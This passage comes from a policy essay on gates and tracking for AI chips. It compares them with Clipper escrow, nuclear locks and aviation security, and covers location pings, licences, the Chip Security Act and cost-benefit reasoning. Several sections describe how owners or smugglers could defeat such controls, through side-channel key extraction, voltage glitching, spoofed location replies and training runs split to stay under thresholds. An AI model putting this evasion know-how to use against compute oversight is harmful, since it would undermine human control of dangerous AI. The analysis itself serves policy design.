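Smid ran the programme at NIST and Denning was one of its outside reviewers, so neither was neutral. Still, the design was careful, since officers from both agencies had to watch the chips being programmed and neither agency had a decoder. Its main weakness as a two-party gate was that both agencies belonged to the same administration.

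In 1994 Blaze, who worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, tested a prototype card from the NSA that used a related chip. The chips were designed to decrypt only after receiving a valid block of access data, but they didn't check the block thoroughly enough. A user could send a false block that the other chip would accept but investigators couldn't use. Criminals could therefore have used the government's strong encryption without giving investigators a way to decrypt their messages. Blaze found this through the card's normal interface, without opening the tamper-resistant chip or knowing its secret cipher.

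NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* pointed out that the flaw affected only the access feature and didn't help anyone read a user's messages. Making a false block also took 28 minutes by Blaze's estimate, or about 42 by Denning and Smid's, which was too long for setting up a phone call but not for sending an email. Blaze had shown that users could get around the gate, but not that it made them less secure.

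Clipper sold poorly in any case. Officials planned to buy 9,000 of the AT&T devices for about $9 million, according to a government planning document archived by the privacy group EPIC (1993). In his caption to a Flickr photograph of one, *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device*, Blaze writes that the government was the only major customer and that most of its units sat unopened for more than ten years. He thinks Clipper would have failed even with a sound design, because it needed expensive hardware when software could encrypt at almost no cost.

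The government gave up seeking this access around 2000, and investigators seem to have managed without it for some time. In the latest annual figures available to Blaze in 2011, they encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps, and it never kept them from the evidence. Those figures predate the encrypted messaging apps that many people now use.

### The argument of "Keys Under Doormats"

By 2015 the director of the FBI and the British prime minister were both asking for exceptional access again. Fifteen specialists replied, including Blaze and also Bellovin, the historian of nuclear locks. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Keys Under Doormats*, argue in roughly these steps:

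1. Good systems throw their keys away. A modern messaging app makes a new key for each conversation and then deletes it, so a thief who breaks in today can't read last year's messages. A government that wants to read last year's messages needs a key that still exists.
2. Every new feature can interact with the others and create flaws. Exceptional access would have to work in products from hundreds of thousands of developers, and its use would be secret, which makes it harder to test.
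3. Somebody has to store the keys, and a thief who takes them can read everything they open.
4. Engineers would normally keep such valuable keys offline or split them among several people. Police want access quickly, which makes both precautions impractical.
5. Other governments would demand the same access. A message between the United States and China might need to be open to both, and nobody has worked out who would hold the keys.

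They conclude that legislators should reject any such requirement until somebody offers a concrete design and answers these problems.

The claim that speed rules out split keys looks too strong, since Clipper's keys were split, but Clipper's plans partly support it. At first the agencies kept the key parts on floppy disks in safes, and officers carried them to the investigators. In the planned final version, the agencies would keep the parts on workstations and send them electronically, so that investigators could start decrypting within two hours. Two agencies would still have had to cooperate, but hackers would have had a route to both.

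Abelson and colleagues also give examples from telephone networks. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown people listened to 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister, through the lawful-access feature of a Vodafone switch. Insiders at Telecom Italia apparently enabled the tapping of 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006. When the NSA examined switches with built-in wiretap access, it found security problems in every one submitted by manufacturers. This result is harder to dismiss as hand-picked because it covers all the switches submitted, although switches without the feature may have had problems too.

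### The breach of American wiretap systems

A 1994 law requires American telephone companies to build wiretap access into their networks. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several companies. The hackers had stolen customers' call records and some private communications, and had copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders.

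That is the kind of theft Abelson and colleagues had warned about. A list of wiretap targets can tell a foreign intelligence service which of its agents are under suspicion. But the hackers may not have broken in through the wiretap systems. A senior FBI official, quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024), said that at two of the companies the hackers had explored other parts of the network before moving to the wiretap system. They used publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, according to *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) by the FCC, the US communications regulator. The access feature therefore made the break-in more damaging, but there is little public evidence that the feature made breaking in easier.

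In January 2025, after the intrusions, the FCC ruled that the 1994 law obliged companies to secure their networks against such attacks. Under new leadership, it rescinded the ruling that November. It now holds that the law requires companies to allow wiretaps in one part of the network but doesn't tell them how to manage the rest. By then, companies had agreed to improve their security voluntarily. Whichever reading is right, a law that requires a gate on chips should state just as clearly who must protect the systems around it.

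Intruders have also breached the FBI's own records. In February 2026 the FBI began investigating unusual activity in a system that stores data on whom its surveillance targets contact. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets' phone numbers* (2026) reports that the breach exposed the targets' phone numbers. The FBI said the intruders got in through a third party. Other news outlets suspected China, but Nextgov/FCW couldn't confirm that. This breach is weaker evidence against built-in access, because the police would keep records of their targets however they tapped the calls.

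### Nvidia's and China's objections

The argument reached AI chips on 31 July 2025, when China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, an AI chip that the company sold in China. The regulator was concerned that somebody could track the chips and turn them off remotely, Fortune (2025) reported. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking features in exported chips, and unnamed American experts who had described Nvidia's tracking and shut-off technology as mature. Those statements give China a reason to worry about future chips, but they aren't evidence of a back door in the H20.

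Nvidia responded to the suspicion, and to the American proposals behind it, in a blog post that August titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. "NVIDIA GPUs do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors," it said. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips Nvidia sells for AI.) The company called such features a gift to hackers and a single point of failure, and compared them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake.

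Nvidia also cited Clipper, whose flaws it said could have let malicious parties tamper with the software. This describes Clipper loosely, because the flaw Blaze found helped users evade government eavesdropping and didn't let outsiders read their calls. Clipper better supports Nvidia's commercial argument that customers avoid products they don't trust, which Nvidia has an obvious interest in making. Some of Nvidia's examples of what a kill switch would endanger, such as game consoles and casino machines, are irrelevant to a rule that covers only large groups of data-centre chips.

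Nvidia did accept optional software that the customer controls. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. On 30 November 2026 it made the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the United States. These newer companies, which rent out AI chips, must use it to prove where their chips are (Stanciuc (2026), *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*). The system covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location from data that the servers report and from signal delays (EconoTimes (2026), *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). Although the tool isn't a kill switch, it went from optional to required in less than a year, and a foreign customer could reasonably wonder what Nvidia, or Washington, will require next.

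Nvidia may have been more relaxed about tracking in private for some time. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors a bill to require location checks, told MIT Technology Review that company representatives had said "of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays the interview, notes that Nvidia's trade association had called the requirements "potentially infeasible". Foster also plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip.

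### What could someone do with each key?

The strongest reply to the Clipper comparison is that a key to a chip's gate needn't unlock any data. The harm from a stolen or misused key depends on the design:

| Design | What a thief could do with the keys | What the rightful holder could do to a foreign customer |
|---|---|---|
| Clipper-style access | Read any calls they had recorded | Read the customer's calls |
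| Operating licence | Run chips that ought to be idle | Stop the chips by withholding licences |
| Remote shut-off | Stop the chips | Stop the chips |
| Processor that enforces changeable rules | Loosen or tighten the rules | Tighten the rules, if the device must accept updates |
| Location check | Disguise where a chip is, or perhaps find it | Learn where the chips are |

Someone who stole a licence-signing key could defeat the gate, but could not read the owner's data any more easily than before. The remaining risk to the owner is an interruption, which an attacker could cause without the key by knocking out the signing service for longer than the licences last. Every chip that depends on the service would then stop. Licences that last for days, as Petrie suggests, would leave time to repair the service.

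Licences can also avoid Clipper's secrecy. The NSA classified Clipper's cipher so that nobody could copy it without the access feature. A chip needs only a public key to check licences, so its designers can publish the whole design and invite others to attack it. The owner also sees each licence arrive, which makes the feature much easier to test than a secret wiretap.

Complexity is still a concern even when the design is open. Abelson and colleagues warn that fixing security flaws in hardware already in use is expensive and often infeasible. An open design also doesn't guarantee that the factory followed it. Petrie's licence-checking blocks are small enough for specialists to examine one closely. The flexHEG guarantee processor is a bigger risk because it has access to everything going in and out of the AI chip. If its approvers could install a rule that copied the owner's data to them,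 it would be a wiretap. Its designers would have to make that impossible, for instance by letting it send out only short messages of a fixed kind that the owner can read.

Whether splitting the keys helps depends on how quickly somebody needs them. Suppose a million chips each need one licence a month. A signing device that makes 1,000 signatures a second would finish in about 17 minutes, so several governments could hold a monthly ceremony like ICANN's and keep their keys offline the rest of the time. If each chip had Petrie's 10,000 separate blocks, and each block needed its own licence, one device would take almost four months, so the ceremony would need many devices. With monthly licences, though, an owner who breaks the rules on the second day can carry on for weeks.

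An emergency shut-off can't work this way. Officials who want to stop a dangerous AI model within minutes need access to their keys at all times, much as Clipper's agencies needed theirs online to meet a two-hour target. The objection about speed therefore applies fully to the emergency shut-off, the gate that most needs protection.

A remote shut-off is also a tempting target, even though it gives no access to data. An attacker who took it over could stop every chip that obeyed it at the same time. The victims would notice, unlike the Greek ministers, and if the chips could restart, they would lose working time rather than secrets. A shut-off that lapses after a day is therefore much safer than one that destroys the chip. Honest customers would bear most of the risk, because a cheat can block the "off" command.

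Location checks avoid most of this risk. In one approach, a trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. This doesn't require the ability to stop the chip or inspect its work. Location checks still pose a privacy risk, since a map of a country's AI chips would interest a rival's military, and monitoring software may report much more than location. A check that reveals only whether the chip is within a permitted region would reduce that risk.

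### A lever over foreign customers

Better cryptography wouldn't remove China's objection. Even if nobody stole a key, a data centre whose chips needed an American signature would stop whenever the US government refused to sign. Abelson and colleagues raised the same problem for encryption when they asked why German or French organisations would use a system open to the US government if they could use a local one.

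Letting the customer's own government sign approvals protects the customer fully only if that government's signature alone can keep the chips running. But then nobody abroad can restrain the customer. Protecting the customer weakens the gate, so no design can satisfy a customer who rejects foreign control altogether. Requiring several governments to agree to a shut-off, or guaranteeing a baseline of permitted uses, would reduce the customer's exposure without removing it.

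A location check makes existing export controls easier to enforce, while giving the exporting country much less control over chips it has already sold. If a chip turned up in the wrong place, the United States could investigate the buyer or refuse to sell that buyer more, but it could not use the check to disable the chip.

Customers may not abandon gated AI chips as they abandoned Clipper. Clipper competed with encryption software that cost almost nothing, while the best AI chips have few substitutes, and Nvidia evidently expects neoclouds to accept tracking. China is the most likely exception, since its government already distrusts American chips and has its own chipmakers to support. A shut-off or licence requirement would give China another reason to buy from those chipmakers, and an American gate would not control their chips.

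## Can such controls scale to AI hardware?

Even if customers accept gates on AI chips, someone has to install them on a great many chips. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a news report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to mainland China. That is roughly fifty times the number of nuclear warheads in the world, and it counts only one chip model in one city. Kennedy's programme to lock American nuclear weapons in Europe had to cover at most about 7,000 weapons, and it ran years late.

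### Chips and warheads compared

Nuclear weapons and AI chips differ on all five of the conditions that help a gate to work:

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Number of objects | About 12,000 | 600,000 in the Hong Kong stockpile alone |
| Operators | Nine states | Cloud and internet companies, universities, governments |
| Frequency of use | None in war since 1945 | All day, every day |
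| Harm from one misuse | Could destroy a city | Almost none from one chip, but perhaps a catastrophe from a model that thousands of chips trained |
| Time to decide | Under ten minutes for retaliation, longer for a first strike | Weeks for a large training run, almost none for a finished model |

The number of chips is a bigger problem for approval than for the lock, because manufacturing more chips doesn't supply more approvers. A fab can build the same circuit into every chip it makes, while Kennedy's engineers had to modify existing weapons, some of which had no room for a lock.

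The number of operators is growing too. According to Crawford's account, several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but calculates at about the same speed, so each company could in principle repeat GPT-4's training in about eleven weeks.

A gate on chips can tolerate some failures, which is a large advantage over a gate on warheads. A single stolen warhead is an emergency, while one H100 would have needed more than 2,000 years to train GPT-4. But if 1% of the Hong Kong stockpile escaped control, those 6,000 chips could finish a run of that size in a little over four months.

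Approvers usually have enough time to review a training run, but larger clusters can finish a run of a given size faster. If all 600,000 chips worked together at the same efficiency, they would match GPT-4's training in about 31 hours, so approvers would have to finish their review before the run began. Based on these figures, the nuclear precedent suits a gate on the few largest training runs much better than a gate on everything chips do.

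### Chips already sold

A lock designed now can't protect the chips already in data centres. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop full hardware controls. It would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If development began at the end of 2026, enough of them would be in use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

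Old chips without locks would supply a shrinking share of AI computing capacity as new chips are added. If the world's capacity doubled every year and every new chip had a lock, the old chips would supply at most one-sixteenth of the total, about 6%, after four years. That could still be enough for a dangerous training run, so an agreement would need to bring the old chips into monitored data centres, as Scher and colleagues propose.

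Some chips already in use have some of the features such controls would need. The H100 has counters that track how many operations it performs and checks that its firmware carries a valid signature. Ansari considers these counters the cheapest way to measure computing on a chip but also the weakest against cheating, because engineers designed them for debugging and firmware can access them. They might satisfy a regulator dealing with a cooperative cloud company, but a rival government would have little reason to trust them.

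### Owners who attack their own chips

Nuclear weapons are kept under constant guard, whereas an AI chip usually belongs to the person the gate is meant to restrain, who may have unsupervised access to it for years.

Ansari sorts the likely attackers by resources. A company that wants to avoid reporting would mostly attack the software, and signed firmware already makes that difficult. A well-funded group outside government could buy equipment to work out a chip's keys from its power use, or disturb the voltage so that the chip skips a check. Ansari doubts that Petrie's security blocks, with about 40,000 transistors each, have enough room for defences against such attacks.

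A state could go further and rewire the circuits with an ion beam, but this is slow. If a laboratory needed a day for each chip, 10,000 chips would take it 27 years. Ansari therefore worries more about a state adding a flaw at the factory, which every chip in a production run would share. Inspectors inside chip factories would look for such flaws.

Ansari argues that the locks needn't be unbreakable. For companies and criminals, breaking one has to cost more than obeying the rules. For states, it is enough that an attack leaves evidence, as a broken seal does at a nuclear site. The standard for states is sensible for chips in a declared data centre, where an inspector can look for damage, but it doesn't help with a chip that has disappeared. It is also more useful for agreements that let states respond to cheating than for gates meant to prevent a single dangerous run, since the run may be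 over by the time somebody finds the evidence.

### Small clusters and better algorithms

Many proposals make the increasingly uncertain assumption that developers train large models in a few big data centres, which inspectors can find. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across several continents over ordinary internet connections. The computers that trained one such model, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

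A developer could also divide a training run among cloud companies so that none of them sees much of it. BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, took 5.8 × 10^23 operations to train. According to a RAND analysis that Ansari cites, a developer could in theory disguise a run of that size as 58 separate runs of 10^22 operations. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty requires no approval for these smaller runs. Cloud companies might notice the split if they checked who their customers were and pooled their records, but they are competitors and may be in different countries.

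This is a strong objection to gates on data centres and on the connections between chips. It is much weaker against a licence that every chip needs, because a run that takes ten thousand chips needs ten thousand licences whether the chips are in one building or fifty. But nobody has built such a licence into AI chips yet, so the objection applies to most of the controls that governments could use now.

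Better algorithms gradually weaken any gate that counts operations, as Scher and colleagues' figures for their draft treaty show. Developers can also get around a limit on training. Ansari describes how a company could train a large "teacher" model that it never releases, then use it to train a smaller model that stays below the limit. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the original computing. A model can also become more capable by using more computing for each answer. Lowering the limit to catch these methods would disrupt a lot of harmless academic and business work.

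Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that "any single point of control will be circumvented" and recommends several layers of control instead. That is a good argument against relying on a chip gate alone, but the gate could still help because new abilities tend to appear first in the models that use the most computing power. If a dangerous ability appeared there first, approvers would see it before small developers could reproduce it, and governments would have time to prepare. How much time is unclear. Scher and colleagues' estimate of how fast algorithms improve suggests years, but Ansari cites evidence that Chinese models have matched leading American ones within months.

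### How many requests could people review?

The number of requests depends mainly on where the limit is. At the efficiency that Sastry and colleagues assume, 600,000 H200s could perform about 5.6 × 10^27 operations in a year. If they did nothing but train models of exactly the size at which approval begins, the approvers would receive:

| Approval begins at | Requests a year | Requests per working day |
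|---|---|---|
| 10^22 operations | 560,000 | 2,200 |
| 10^24 | 5,600 | 22 |
| 10^25 | 560 | 2 |
| 10^26 | 56 | About one a week |

The real numbers for 600,000 chips would be lower, because many of the chips would run finished models, but the world has far more chips than that. Experts would have time to examine and debate each run if they received one request a week, but at 2,200 a day, approvers would soon click through them as the Norwegian hospital staff did with their warnings.

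The European Union's AI Act already sets a threshold of 10^25 operations for training a model. Developers who cross it must assess and reduce serious risks, among other duties, but they don't need anyone's approval. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the threshold to 10^26, which would cut the number of training runs above it in the table to a tenth. Either threshold would need regular revision, rising as ordinary models grow and falling as algorithms improve.

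Below the line, software has to make the decisions. Ansari reports that one kind of software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, from signs such as power use and network traffic. Suppose it checks 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training runs, and misclassifies 5% of the training runs and 5% of the other jobs. It would find 95 of the training runs and wrongly flag 495 other jobs, so about five out of six alarms would be false. Nobody has systematically tested it against developers who disguise their work.

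The alternative is for the governments to agree on a rule and let the chips enforce it, as flexHEG would. This removes the queue, but the governments would no longer consider each run individually, and any loophole in the rule would apply to every chip at once. A workable system would probably use rules for nearly everything and ask people to approve only the largest runs.

### Twenty mechanisms and their readiness

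Ansari reviewed proposals for controlling AI hardware and grouped them into 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Each received one or more of four ratings. "Currently deployable" means that a working system or prototype exists. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no basic research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear path to construction. Some mechanisms have different ratings for their simple and demanding versions:

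| Rating | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud billing records, power use, trade data, recognising training jobs when operators cooperate | On-site inspections | Refusing cloud customers, export controls, reporting of large runs |
| Near-term | Identity checks on cloud customers, chip registers, location checks by software, recognising disguised training jobs | Commercial hardware that proves what software it is running | Limits on cluster size, controls on chipmaking supplies |
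| Requires R&D | Counting operations on the chip | Proof of how a developer trained a model, flexHEG, proofs that resist attack by a state | Off-switches inside chips, remote shut-off, licences that hardware enforces |
| Speculative | None | Shared control of training runs | Network limits inside chips, remote shut-off that other states would accept |

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms an international treaty needs most are the least mature. Time is also limited because governments can insist on new features in AI chips only while a few companies make nearly all the advanced ones, and China is investing heavily to change that. Developing and spreading the controls will take years, which could use up most of the time governments have to impose them.

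Ansari based these ratings on judgements in published papers and chose the more cautious rating where the papers disagreed. The gap may also be smaller than it looks, because on-site inspection is in the top row and a treaty could start with inspectors and add hardware later. The prospects for shared consent are poor, however. The controls in the top row either monitor activity or leave the decision to one company or government, and the only mechanism that requires several parties to approve a run is in the bottom row.

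A high rating doesn't mean that a mechanism works well, either. Export controls are in the top row, but smugglers have evaded them on a huge scale.

### Where are the smuggled chips?

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 of these chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough to match one or two of the most powerful AI supercomputers of early 2026.

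The estimate is very uncertain because researchers have to estimate how much smuggling nobody detected. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten schemes, which together give a minimum. The total is twice that amount if half of all smuggling is hidden, and ten times that amount if 90% is hidden.

Smuggling is easy partly because a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, September 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace likely smuggling routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, has very few resources to trace such routes, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

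The bureau could start by checking where chips are after they are sold. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, compared five ways to check: visiting the chips, having owners mail them in, inspecting them by video, using inventory software, and locating them with "pings", which measure signal delay. Feldgoise told Tavenner that a good method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria.

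A ping can show that a chip is within a certain distance of a server because no signal travels faster than light. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server, which rules out mainland China. A slow answer proves much less, because a congested network can cause the same delay.

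CSET simulated more than 10 million combinations of conditions, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. That consistency is impressive, though the result depends on the costs and detection rates CSET considered plausible. CSET recommends pings with a small number of physical inspections. Feldgoise also said pings have serious limitations.

A chip that is switched off can't respond to pings, so pings couldn't have located the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong while they were in storage. Pings also don't show who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rented computing power from a data centre in another country, the chips would pass every location check because they hadn't moved.

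Smugglers could also try to fake the answers. Each chip proves its identity with a secret key, and someone who extracted the key could use an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer in place of a chip in Shenzhen. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by a physical fingerprint instead. Their prototype identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. Smugglers would also have a strong incentive to learn to imitate a fingerprint.

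Even honest owners would create work for the bureau. If 600,000 chips had to respond to a check once a week and 1% failed to do so because of repairs or network faults, the bureau would have 6,000 unexplained missed responses a week. Grouping them by data centre would help, since a whole rack failing to respond is more suspicious than one faulty chip, but staff would still have to investigate some of them. Automation lets the check cover any number of chips, but the bureau would then be short of people to follow up on missed responses.

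### The Chip Security Act

A bill now before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would make some form of location check compulsory for exported AI chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, who has no legal training but quotes the text, compares the version that a House committee approved in March 2026 with the original from May 2025. All the deadlines run from the day the bill becomes law, except where the table says otherwise:

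| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days | 1 year |
| Companies must report when a check fails | 180 days | 1 year |
| Government assesses stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |
| Stronger mechanisms | The Commerce Department must require suitable ones | It may require them, within 2 years of finishing the assessment |

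If the bill became law in December 2026, the first checks might not be required until December 2027, and the stronger ones not until the end of 2030. The Commerce Department could move faster and could choose which mechanism to require, as pings are only one of about four options.

Another option is a "periodic" audit at the customer's site. Rehman objects that an owner who knows the date can move chips around before the auditors arrive, which is why nuclear inspectors also make short-notice visits. This seems a real weakness, but the department could fix it by choosing random dates.

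The Semiconductor Industry Association, Nvidia's trade association, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America. Its description is hard to reconcile with what Congressman Bill Foster says Nvidia told him privately.

The evidence since then favours Foster on feasibility. Ansari cites an estimate that software pings would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Nvidia's own system now covers more than 100,000 chips, although Hoefer (2025) argued in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that tracking every advanced chip wasn't yet viable. It is still fair to call such checks "untested" against determined smugglers, since most of Nvidia's customers have no reason to cheat.

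The Act does not create a gate, because a failed check leads to a report and the chip keeps working. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill, says that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. The clause it quotes, from a version before March 2026, is weaker. Under that clause, nobody may interpret the bill as requiring a kill switch or a geofence, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area, but a company could still add either voluntarily.

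Foster originally wanted to go further, and Reuters reported in 2025 that he planned a bill to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The stricter licensing bill he plans for 2027 would return to that idea. A location check could make it easier to block unlicensed chips, because the check would already require a secure identity for each chip and a working connection to a trusted server. This is one reason supporters of licences might welcome the Act and Nvidia's foreign customers might distrust it.

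The Act now has a good chance of becoming law. In July 2026, legislators moved to add it and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, a step that *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described as a new escalation in the technological rivalry with China. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that his was the last approval congressional leaders needed to include them. The final text was due within days, and both chambers still had to vote on it.

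Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than 50 years, so measures included in one rarely face a separate vote. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) argues that this route has inhibited debate about the Act. This criticism has some merit because a system for locating every exported AI chip deserves scrutiny even if it can't switch any of them off.

### An emergency stop for models

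The AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order models shut down. The bill avoids most of the problems of scale because companies could train and run their models without asking for consent, so there would be no queue of requests. James notes that it also exempts incidents that occur during red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

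This approach is convenient, but nothing happens until somebody notices a problem. An order to the developer would also come too late if a thief had already copied the weights to other computers. The bill's threshold of $100 million in training costs also becomes less strict as chips improve, because the same sum buys more computing. A limit on the number of operations would avoid this problem, though better algorithms would still weaken both kinds of limit.

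## When is a gate worth its cost?

A gate is worth having if it prevents more harm than it causes. Over a year, it pays when

fall in the probability of disaster × loss from the disaster > running cost + cost of delay + cost of wrongful refusals

The running cost is usually the easiest of these to find, and it may be small. Kennedy's nuclear locks cost about $3,300 each, and SecureDNA screens a million base pairs for 80 cents. The hardest to find is how much the gate lowers the probability of disaster, because a disaster that happens once a century, if at all, leaves almost no record to measure.

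Break-even analysis calculates how much a gate would have to reduce the yearly probability of a disaster to cover its cost. Analysts can then judge whether a reduction that large is plausible without estimating the actual reduction. A gate that costs $2 million a year and guards against a $1 billion loss has to cut the yearly probability by 0.2 percentage points. If the probability without the gate is 1%, the gate has to prevent a fifth of such disasters. If it is 0.1%, the gate can't pay for itself, because even eliminating the danger would save only $1 million a year on average.

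### Cockpit doors and air marshals

The best-known use of this method on a gate concerns aircraft. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States required hardened cockpit doors and hired thousands of air marshals, armed officers who fly among the passengers. Stewart and Mueller, in *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures*, compared the two in 2008 by the cost of each life saved:

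| | Hardened doors | Air marshals |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $40 million | $900 million |
| Share of the risk removed | 16.67% | 1.67% |
| Lives saved a year | 50 | 5 |
| Cost per life saved | $800,000 | $180 million |
| Share of the risk it must remove to pass | 1.33% | 30% |

American regulators typically cap the acceptable cost per life saved at between $1 million and $10 million, and the last row uses $10 million. The comparison counts lost sales at least for marshals, whose cost includes about $195 million in revenue that airlines lose by giving them free seats, mostly in first class.

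The shares of risk removed are based on these assumptions. Without new security, an attack like that of 2001 would kill 3,000 people every ten years, an average of 300 a year. Intelligence, passenger screening and other measures before boarding remove half of that risk. Doors, marshals, and resistance by passengers and crew would each remove a third of the other half if marshals were on every flight, but marshals are on perhaps one flight in ten.

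The equal split is arbitrary, and Stewart and Mueller suspect that passengers deserve more of the credit, but a different split would hardly change the conclusion. On their other figures, the doors would still be worth their cost if such an attack came only once in 125 years, while the marshals would be worth theirs only if there were almost two a year.

A more serious omission is the harm that a locked door can do. A crash like that of Germanwings flight 9525, which killed 150 people, would cancel the benefit of saving fifty lives a year if one happened in the United States every three years. Nothing like that has happened, so the doors still look well worth their cost. But if attacks like that of 2001 happen much less often than once every ten years, the margin is smaller than the cost per life suggests.

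Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, revised the method to include economic losses as well as deaths. The formula became

net benefit = probability of an otherwise successful attack × loss × extra share of attacks foiled − cost of the measure

One estimate puts the loss from a hijacked airliner at $10 billion to $100 billion, with $50 billion as a reasonable middle figure. A second gate for the cockpit, a light folding barrier, would block the aisle while a pilot has the main door open. Installing barriers on every American airliner would cost an estimated $13.5 million a year and foil another 5% of attacks. At the middle figure, the barriers would be worth their cost if the chance of a successful attack without them were at least 0.54% a year ($13.5 million divided by 5% of $50 billion), or about once in 200 years.

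Marshals, who by then cost $1.2 billion a year, would be worth the money only if more than two attacks a year would otherwise succeed. Even that threshold was too low, because Stewart and Mueller had rounded the marshals' contribution up from 0.6% to 1%. Without the rounding, it would take four attacks a year.

Marshals do badly partly because the other safeguards leave them few attacks to stop. In this model, the measures already in place stop 93% of hijackings without marshals, armed pilots or the new barriers. With the barriers and twice as many armed pilots, cutting $900 million from the marshals' budget would let through only one more attack in a thousand. The model assumes that each safeguard works independently of the others, which isn't always true. Still, the same reasoning applies to AI chips, where a gate is worth much less if inspectors already watch the data centres than if nobody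 does.

The marshals again failed a cost-benefit test in Stewart and Mueller's *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks* (2018), this time as a defence against bombs, while police work and sniffer dogs passed. The paper also cites an earlier analysis of how risk-averse a government would have to be to keep the marshals anyway. With a 1% yearly chance of attack, even a very risk-averse decision-maker had only a 48% chance of preferring to keep them.

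### Card readers at American ports

A gate can also fail the test because it covers too much. In 2016 the US Coast Guard issued a rule requiring some port facilities to check workers' identity cards with biometric readers. According to *DHS Submits RAND Report to Congress*, the research organisation RAND later found that about 1,500 facilities would need the readers, compared with the Coast Guard's estimate of 525. If each site costs the same, the rule has to prevent almost three times as much harm to break even.

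The Department of Homeland Security told Congress that the benefits of the TWIC-reader rule, as proposed, were "unlikely to exceed" its costs, and that covering fewer facilities would improve the result. The quotation comes from AFPM's *TWIC Study 30 Day ICR Comments*, which was submitted by industry groups whose members would have to buy the readers, but the conclusion is the department's. The Coast Guard's *TWIC-Reader Requirements; Second Delay of Effective Date* has since delayed the rule for certain facilities until May 2029.

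The lesson applies fairly directly to chips. If someone can identify the few sites that could train a dangerous model, gating only those sites provides most of the benefit of gating every site at a small part of the cost.

### A sum for AI chips

The following example uses round numbers for illustration. Suppose the world spends $300 billion a year on AI chips and a gate adds 1% to the price, or $3 billion a year. Suppose also that the disaster it guards against would cost $10 trillion. Then the gate has to cut the yearly probability of that disaster by

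$3 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 0.0003, or 0.03 percentage points

That is three chances in 10,000. At the H100's 2025 price of about $31,000, $300 billion would buy nearly ten million chips, and the gate would add about $310 to the price of each. The required cut rises in proportion to spending, so it would be 0.06 percentage points if the world spent $600 billion a year and 0.1 percentage points if it spent $1 trillion.

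Three chances in 10,000 sounds like very little, but whether a gate can achieve it depends on how likely the disaster is without one:

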